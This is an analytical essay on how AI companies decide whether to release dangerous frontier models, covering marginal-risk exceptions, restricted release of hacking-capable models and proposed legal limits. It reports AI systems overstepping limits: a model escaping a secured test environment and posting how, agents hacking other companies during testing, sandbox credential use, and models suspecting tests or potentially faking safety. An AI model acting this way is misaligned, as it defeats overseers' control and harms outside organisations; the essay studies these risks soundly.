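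Harm from a model's own unauthorised actions is much closer to the bottom row. A model could sabotage its successor's training, or break into another organisation's systems without instructions, whether or not a rival has released its own model. Each new model therefore adds another possible source of harm. Scripps News reports that models have already breached other companies during testing, though on a smaller scale.

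Two models trained in similar ways might share a flaw and misbehave in the same year. That would raise *q* and make the second model's contribution look smaller. But the public could then suffer two severe events, which the formula treats the same as one.

A company should therefore do the calculation separately for misuse and for the model's own conduct. Anthropic's procedure does not require this. OpenAI would probably do so if it applied its condition carefully, because a rival's poor filters are very little evidence of whether OpenAI's own model will obey instructions.

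This distinction creates a problem for Appendix A, which concerns AI that automates AI research. Much of the feared harm there comes from the systems themselves or from people inside the company, so a rival's model does little to reduce the harm Anthropic's would add. The appendix's argument therefore has to depend mainly on the second claim, that stopping would give the lead to somebody worse.

### If both companies reason this way

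When several companies each count only the marginal risk of their own release, their figures can add up to less than the total risk. If attackers choose the worse-protected model, withdrawing the 1.5% model changes nothing, and withdrawing the 2% model lowers the total only to 1.5%. The first company can truthfully claim to add no risk and the second only half a percentage point, while the public bears 2%. If both models carried a 1.5% risk, each company could show that its release added none.

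If neither company has launched but each expects the other to, each may conclude that its own release will add little risk, and both launch. This can happen even though neither has lied or misjudged the other. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is the weak part of that definition, because the rival can avoid the risk from its own model even if Anthropic can't, and Anthropic can likewise avoid the risk that its rival treats as unavoidable.

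OpenAI's clause partly answers this, because the company must confirm that the other developer has already acted, so the first company to launch can't use the exception. Anthropic's first scenario gives less protection, since the duty to delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. No developer will have that evidence if they all expect their rivals to catch up within months.

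A supporter can reply that the problem hardly arises in the nine-day case, where the rival's product is already on sale. That seems right for the launch decision, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep the model available indefinitely. If the rival improves its safeguards and cuts its risk from 2% to 1%, attackers will prefer the company's 1.5% model, and a release that added no risk will now add half a percentage point. The company would need to repeat the comparison and tighten its safeguards in response. Anthropic revisits its risks every three to six months, which offers some protection, though attackers may notice the change sooner.

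The duty to stay more protective than the rival is the best safeguard against a spiral. If a company follows it, the exception can't push the weakest level of protection any lower. But the company can still weaken its own protections a lot. With a rival at 2%, it could let its own risk rise from 0.5% to 1.9% and still be the safer of the two. If attackers would have used the rival's model anyway, the total risk stays at 2%. If the risks are independent, the total rises from about 2.5% to about 3.9%. The duty is therefore not much use without OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

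### Who measures the rival, and who checks the result

All these rules depend on a company being able to tell how well its rival's model is protected. It can learn something by buying access and having its testers give the rival's model the same tasks to see how often the filters block them. The testers can't easily see how the rival vets its special customers, what its monitoring catches afterwards, or how well it guards the model's weights. They might find that the filters are weak without learning that the rival's staff close abusive accounts within the hour. The rival can also change its safeguards without notice.

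Anthropic responds that developers should invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check. This would help, but a company with weak safeguards has little reason to document them for a competitor. Anthropic itself withholds some information from its public reports because it might help other developers move faster.

The company also decides for itself whether it meets the conditions for release. Any release rule has this problem to some extent, even a fixed one, because somebody has to decide whether the model reached the threshold. Comparison with a competitor adds a second judgement, about the competitor, made by people who benefit from judging it harshly.

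Anthropic's research threshold shows how much discretion the first judgement alone can leave. In February 2026 Anthropic planned to treat the threshold as crossed when a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July it had revised the test. Under the new test, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, the threshold would not be met if other things had slowed down enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define. That is reasonable, but the definition also determines when the duties in Appendix A begin, and Anthropic was revising it while approaching the threshold.

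The measurements were also close to the threshold. Anthropic reported in August that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to Zinner. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, when it could probably have defended waiting. That counts in its favour, though it made the declaration in a filing to investors, where leaving out bad news carries legal risk.

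METR's review suggests that outsiders can constrain this kind of judgement if they see the evidence. But METR could not assess Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the November decision rested on such expectations. Mowshowitz concludes that a policy built on "strong arguments", which the company can rewrite at any time, comes down to trust. He is mostly right about Appendix A. The marginal-risk procedure requires a little less trust because it produces a written comparison that others can later check against what the rival's model did.

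Supporters of the exception consider this disclosure very important. A company that quietly holds back a model may teach the public nothing, whereas one that publishes a report admitting that the whole industry, itself included, imposes a high risk gives legislators something to act on. But Risk Reports come out every few months, and a warning published after the launch is no use to a customer deciding whether to connect the model to its network. The disclosure would do more good if the company had to publish it before the release.

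### Nine days with a rival on the market

On this view, the company should immediately have some of its testers test the rival's model, using the same tasks, tools and hours as in the tests of its own model. If the rival's model breaks into the same kinds of systems and its filters are easier to get past, the company can fairly argue that launching with its existing safeguards would add little misuse. It should take that argument to the board before the launch, publish the comparison with the release, and set a date to repeat the comparison.

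The company would still need to show separately that its own model won't break into systems on its own initiative, because the rival's product is not evidence of that. Nine days may not be enough to do this and finish the comparison. If the comparison is unfinished on the ninth day, the company does not yet know that its release adds little, and OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would rule out the exception. The company would then have to meet its ordinary safeguards or delay the release, as it would if there were no rival.

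## The case for releasing under restrictions

Most of what a capable model does for its customers is harmless. A bank translating old code into a new language doesn't need a model that can break into networks, but a hospital's security team may need almost exactly that. If the developer considers only a full release or none, it either denies the bank a safe tool or gives criminals a dangerous one. Supporters of restricted release think the developer should set access according to the danger, deciding separately who may use the model, for what, and starting when.

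Restricted release is becoming normal practice for models that are good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that leading developers were converging on selective access as a way to control such models and still make money from them. OpenAI later launched GPT-6 Astra under restrictions. The commercial appeal of this approach is a reason to examine it closely, since a company that has promised a launch date will be easily persuaded by it.

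### What each restriction costs

Selling only to vetted customers gives up the most revenue of any restriction that still allows sales. The company needs staff to check each applicant, and it loses everyone who doesn't qualify or won't wait.

A developer can keep most of its market by selling one model in two versions. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. The main drawback is that Fable's filters also block harmless work. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

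Passing risky requests to a weaker model makes restrictions less disruptive for users. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When one flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. A biology lab would have been switched much more often than that average suggests, because at launch most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. It was unclear whether customers paid Fable's price for an answer from Opus, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

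Monitoring can also reduce sales. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. iTnews points out that regulated industries need to be able to opt out of such storage. Some of the more careful customers may therefore be unable to sign up.

Widening access in stages takes time, and customers who have to wait may go to a rival. But the company sees how each group uses the model before it admits the next, and it makes some sales, which it would not if it kept the model internal.

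### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers saw this as a wise precaution and others as a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI moved to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told the US Congress in June that this approach was a prototype for responsible norms. OpenAI published the full model in November.

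The feared harms never appeared, perhaps because the delay helped or perhaps because OpenAI had overestimated the model. We can't tell which from nine months without incident. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, argued at the time that staging did little good because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. Her criticism applies to every restricted release, since the restrictions help only until others catch up. OpenAI was also publishing the model itself for anyone to copy, so it could not reverse a stage that went badly, whereas a company that sells access over the internet can at least close an account.

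The industry mostly stopped withholding models and instead released them with safeguards. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, which revived withholding seven years later.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within weeks found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was 16 years old and was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's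 servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

Mythos Preview could also write working attacks, which worried Anthropic more than the bug-finding alone. The Decoder reports Anthropic's comparison of the model with its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a trial on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus took control of one. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 66.6%. A company that relied on that benchmark alone could easily have missed how much better the new model was at writing attacks.

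Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it wanted to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

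Access widened quickly after that. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its existing partners. A US government order forced Fable 5 offline within three days, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported, but only temporarily. By November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared, the price of output had fallen by about two-thirds. (Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word.)

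| Launch in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| June | Fable 5 | Anyone, with filters | $10 / $50 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Existing partners | $10 / $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Anyone, with filters | $8 / $40 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and biology organisations | $8 / $40 |

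*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. On June 9, Anthropic said it had them. It may have finished its testing in between. More likely, the safeguards were still not precise enough on June 2, since Anthropic had described making them both strong and precise as a major challenge, and it launched Fable 5 with filters that it admitted were too broad. Either way, Anthropic's stated condition for release included no measurable test, so nobody outside the company could have known on June 2 how close it was to meeting that condition.

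### Early public use or a head start for defenders

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The company had been using the first version internally since February 24. During such a gap, staff can use the model to build a stronger one while the public and most officials see only weaker products. When the stronger model comes out, society has to adapt to a sudden jump in capability. Earlier releases would let people learn what the models can do, use them for safety research and prepare defences, and would stop a small group from having the best AI to itself.

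The essay's more fundamental concern is that a company may make the decisive mistake before launch. If it lets a model with bad aims automate its AI research, that model can shape its successor's aims. Testing the successor before public release may then be too late, because the successor might be able to appear safe or resist attempts to stop it. The essay therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

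The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that early release helps rivals with their own AI research, which may be the biggest drawback. Its verdict on Mythos also rests partly on a judgement that models at that level pose little risk of global catastrophe, but an attack that falls far short of one can still take down a hospital's network.

Anthropic's case for delay is that a restricted release lets defenders repair software before rivals release similar models. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and feared that some would release them without adequate safeguards. By that month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When a partner repairs a shared program such as Linux, organisations without access to Mythos can install the repair too.

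Finding a flaw is quicker than fixing it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing what the models find. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected attackers using AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term. The number of flaws that can be found also grows as models improve. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. A head start seems to let defenders deal with the flaws that one generation of models can find, and they then need another before the next generation spreads.

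A filtered public version partly satisfies both sides, provided the filters work. Fable 5 gave the public most of the abilities of a Mythos-class model about fifteen weeks after Mythos entered internal use, while the filters reserved the hacking skills for defenders. The essay's objections apply more strongly to a release limited to vetted partners, which, according to the essay, would probably miss most of the benefits of public use.

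### Do the restrictions hold?

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, which suggests that the 1,000 hours without success are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can detect and stop an attacker before the jailbreak spreads. This is a sensible defence against ordinary crime, but it is weaker against a patient group planning one serious attack, because the group may need to succeed only once.

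The filters have also become more permissive. Axios reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, would cut cybersecurity interruptions by roughly 60% for some users. Anthropic then recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2. If both cuts applied to the same users, about 16% of the original blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4).

Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, and that could well be true, since its first filters blocked a lot of harmless work. A drop in the number of blocks can't confirm this, because blocks also fall when a filter misses more attacks. Outsiders would need to know how often skilled attackers succeed against each version. Commercial pressure also favors looser filters, because customers complain when a filter stops honest work but rarely notice when it lets an attack through.

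Vetting has gaps, and some depend on where the customer buys. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the application scheme for security professionals, requires by default that people can review automated warnings. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models in Amazon's cloud, doesn't yet support this, so Anthropic closed the programme on Bedrock to everyone except customers it had already exempted from its data storage rule. That is better than admitting everyone, but it means Anthropic relies heavily on having chosen those customers well.

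Anthropic withholds its highest level of access from customers who come through other companies' coding tools. Yet Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through a code-scanning product called Claude Security, according to Help Net Security. The product presumably gives them less freedom than direct access to the model. Even so, this is broader access than "vetted organisations only" suggests, and a list of flaws in widely used software would also interest an attacker.

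### Who gets protected first

Selective access gives an AI company influence over whose networks are safe, which is why Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers". Anthropic picked the first Mythos partners, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell its models through their cloud services. Unlike most smaller banks, JPMorganChase could scan its systems with Mythos Preview in April.

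Anthropic has since published its reasons for refusing applicants. They include work that isn't defensive, an identity it can't confirm, and a legal environment that might force the customer to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews each new organisation for the top level of access together with the US government. These rules are understandable, but a hospital in a country on bad terms with the US needs protection as much as any other hospital.

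The number of protected organisations has grown, and independent researchers can now apply for the lowest level of access. Anyone can use the public models to look for flaws in their own code. But Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced tools, and it had admitted about 200. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Letting such a body choose the customers would answer the objection better than adding more partners.

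One of Fable 5's restrictions served Anthropic's own interests more directly. According to iTnews, the model launched with a hidden measure that made it less useful to anyone trying to build a competing frontier model. This might slow dangerous research, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Because the measure was hidden, users couldn't challenge it.

### "Too dangerous to release" as advertising

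Mythos, like GPT-2, raised the suspicion that its developer was exaggerating the danger for publicity. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator quoted in The Decoder, calls saying that a model is too dangerous to release "a great way to build buzz", though he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted. He is probably right on both counts. Other people could examine the repaired flaws, and for many unrepaired ones Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints, which let outsiders check later that it had not invented them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had separately said that AI-generated security reports were obviously wrong or poor some months earlier, but that "the world switched" about a month before he spoke.

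This evidence supports the claim about the danger, but it can't show that safety alone determined who got access and when. Anthropic said it rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it expected very high demand and had limited computing capacity. A company short of capacity could describe the same kind of rationing as a safety precaution. When a company first restricts a model, the best protection is for it to publish a condition for widening access, so that people can later check whether it kept to that condition.

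### What restrictions on customers leave out

Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from the model's own actions. The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview, while in internal use, escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites.

Vetting has the same limitation, because a trustworthy hospital can still run a model that does something nobody asked for. Anthropic warned its partners not to leave Mythos Preview unsupervised where its actions could be hard to reverse.

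Anthropic gave its vetted partners Mythos 5 in June, and newer versions have behaved much better in testing. Anthropic put the models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than earlier models that it suspected it was in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

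### A guarded launch in nine days

The company should keep its launch date only if it releases a guarded version and already has filters from earlier models that it can tighten. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and its filters were still too broad. With nine days, the company should accept even broader filters and send nearly every request about network security to its older model. Outside experts should spend as much of the remaining time as possible trying to get past the filters. If they succeed, the company has to delay the public launch and can sell only to vetted customers.

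The company should first vet the three customers that have signed. It should tell them now which requests the older model will answer, and charge the older model's price for those. A customer that bought the model for security work may need the less guarded version, but should get it only after the company checks who will use it and how well the customer protects its accounts. Anthropic aims to complete such reviews within seven business days, which is at least nine calendar days, so the company should start these immediately.

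A rival already sells a comparable model, so defenders may have little or no head start left. The company should offer the less guarded version to maintainers of widely used software before launch, as soon as they pass the same checks, and for free if necessary.

Filters on customers' requests don't stop a model from breaking into systems on its own initiative. If the company can't make a good case that its model won't do this, it should not launch even the restricted version. If it does launch, it should publish the condition that must be met each time before it widens access, based on how often expert attackers get past the filters.

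## The case for limits set jointly or by law

A company usually makes the final decision itself, whether it holds back its model, compares it with a rival's or restricts who can use it. Supporters of outside limits object that nobody should judge their own case, least of all nine days before a launch with customers waiting. They also think a company shouldn't lose business for waiting when a rival doesn't. A limit that binds every developer prevents this, because the rival has to wait too.

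Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the collective action problem among AI companies to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Voluntary promises don't solve this, because a company gains most by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Mowshowitz quotes him approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

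Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that lawsuits after the event may not be enough. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims, but nobody can pay for a large enough catastrophe. The piece therefore calls for licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to halt dangerous work. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with every safety rule.

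An agreement between companies could remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but the companies would still judge their own compliance unless outsiders checked it. A law can remove that disadvantage and provide outside checks, if the people enforcing it understand what they are checking. The 2026 proposals differ a good deal on this.

### What the employees asked for in July

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that a day later the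 letter had 1,224 signatories and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", in a sentence that the software developer Reece (2026) quoted on his site. They did not propose a limit. The sentence leaves open who would use the option, at what level of capability, and who would check that everyone had slowed down. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

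Still, these people would be among the first to be slowed down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that in an international race to the bottom "no nation will win" (Deseret News, 2026). The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its own agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt its defences.

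### Amodei's plan for September and his rules for November

Amodei had already called for a law in June. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company, so they could check training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first.

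He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not mean that training should stop. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He didn't specify in his September plan what pace would be too fast.

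On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Two of them could stop a launch:

- Government agencies or licensed firms would test frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that authorities could then follow a defined procedure to block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
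- An authority could also block a model that had passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

The other three principles require companies to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, to let embedded evaluators work inside the company, and to observe a waiting period. During this period of 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve that model's successors, but it could continue safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period.

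The waiting period limits how often AI can be used to build better AI. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds of improvement a year (365 ÷ 90), and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. But the rule doesn't limit how large each improvement can be, and a company might try to split one large improvement into several small ones that don't trigger the wait. The rule also doesn't delay sales, so in the nine-day case the company could launch on time and observe the waiting period afterwards.

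The thresholds for blocking a model matter more in that case, and Amodei hasn't proposed any. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. He has good reason to, since Anthropic has found its own thresholds hard to write and would be subject to the agency's. But until the thresholds are set, people who accept all five principles could still disagree about whether the company may launch next week.

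Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would make companies change what they do. He doesn't see how legislators could define a risk report in a way that would stop an unwilling company from writing one without learning or changing anything. He also says companies are not giving embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The power to block releases would help with the first problem if the agency ran its own tests rather than only reading the company's report.

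Others want a much stricter limit. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. A ban on superintelligence would not settle the nine-day case, because a model can be very good at breaking into networks without being superintelligent.

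### OpenAI's proposals: perplexity and human control

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more measurable limit in a November 22 essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wants developers to agree not to train models beyond a certain level of skill at predicting text until they can understand and monitor AI better.

A language model reads a text and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen before. For each token that actually comes next, testers take the probability *p* that the model gave it, and then average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

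log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, meaning it was as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

OpenAI published its models' scores on company code that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* give the figures in the first and last columns below. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the standard natural logarithms.

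| Log-perplexity | Chance given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", expected |

Pachocki also links scores below 0.8 to a jump in cybersecurity skills. The score differences are small for such large changes in ability, so a limit would need careful measurement.

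Comparing models' prediction scores across companies is hard because companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average even if two models predict the text equally well. Suppose the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to a text add up to 910. The score is 0.91 if the company's method divides the text into 1,000 tokens, but 0.76 if it divides the text into 1,200. The second method would make a model at GPT-4's level appear to have reached the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Testers can fix this by averaging over characters instead.

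Choosing the test text is harder. Models trained mostly on code will predict code better than models trained mostly on novels. OpenAI's rivals also can't run the test without its private code, and if OpenAI published the code, models could learn it. An independent body could keep a secret test set and run it at every company. It would have to check whether companies were doing badly on purpose, since a limit of this kind gives them a reason to.

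Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without its score changing. This makes perplexity a poor test for deciding whether to release a model. A company could discover nine days before launch that its model can break into networks when given better tools, even though its perplexity hasn't changed since last month. The measure might work better as an early warning before an expensive training run.

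The OpenAI chief scientist's example of the safety milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But Reuters found that he doesn't specify what the milestone is, how it would be measured or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The first reports on the proposal didn't mention any other developer agreeing to it. OpenAI did give up something by publishing figures that help its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than a call for cooperation alone.

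Altman backed Pachocki's essay, and on November 30 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a broader proposal. They want to limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human abilities and put safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. They argue that people might lose control of even an obedient system if they could no longer understand its decisions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones.

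This proposal targets the right incentive, but nobody has a unit for measuring how much more intelligent a machine is than a person. A model can be far better than any human at finding software flaws and worse than a junior employee at managing a project. Regulators would therefore need a separate limit for each dangerous ability, and the proposal would then look a lot like the capability thresholds that companies already have, with someone else enforcing them.

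### Which rules can stop a release now

The European Union gives a public authority the clearest legal power over frontier models. Elsewhere, most rules require companies to disclose what they do.

| Rule | What a developer must do | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models | Yes. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
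| EU code of practice | Signatories launch only if they judge the risks acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office | Not under the code itself |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | No. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | No. Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
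| US pre-release access | Let CAISI test models, if the developer agrees | Not formally |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditing | No |

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules on frontier AI models since August 2026. Developers don't need its approval before a launch, so it may withdraw a model that attackers have already used. A developer that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The EU can only protect its own market, so the company could go on selling the model elsewhere.

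The code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter would require the company in the nine-day case to delay its launch in Europe if the company found the risk unacceptable. The company would judge the risk by criteria it had largely written itself, though the AI Office could ask to see them.

California's law, SB 53, works in a similar way. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published rules, but it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. The threat of fines makes a safety framework enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The state would presumably hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, not the policy.

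New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. If the ban had survived, the company's lawyers would have had to consider whether they could defend the launch in court, a much better question than whether the paperwork is complete.

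The White House accord of September 29, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is the nearest thing American companies have to a joint commitment. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But an auditor who finds a problem nine days before launch can only report it, and the company can still launch without breaking the law.

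### How Washington delayed GPT-5.6

The US government has also stopped releases without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers after officials examined it and found capabilities similar to some that already worried them. In the same period, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its newest models for several weeks.

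Despite commercial pressure, OpenAI delayed a major product it was ready to sell and accepted narrower access. The government also intervened against two competitors within weeks of each other, so neither could take all the customers the other had to turn away. This is roughly what supporters of outside limits want, and it happened much faster than Congress could have passed a law.

But Fortune describes the administration as restricting and selectively releasing models with "few rules or transparency". OpenAI had no published threshold to check its model against before setting a launch date. Its customers couldn't tell what would end the delay, and the public couldn't judge whether officials had been too strict or had given in too soon. The next administration can make the same request of a company just because it dislikes that company.

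The Common Dreams piece is right that the US has no proper system for licensing or halting frontier models, but a company would be unwise to assume that the government can't stop a release. The GPT-5.6 delay is evidence that officials have enough influence to impose a hold, and a good reason to set written rules for when they may do so.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Even if both companies in the nine-day case would prefer to wait, an agreement between their chief executives to do so could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay a product are limiting what customers can buy.

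AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous might break antitrust law even if their motive was good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The AI companies would be making a similar argument.

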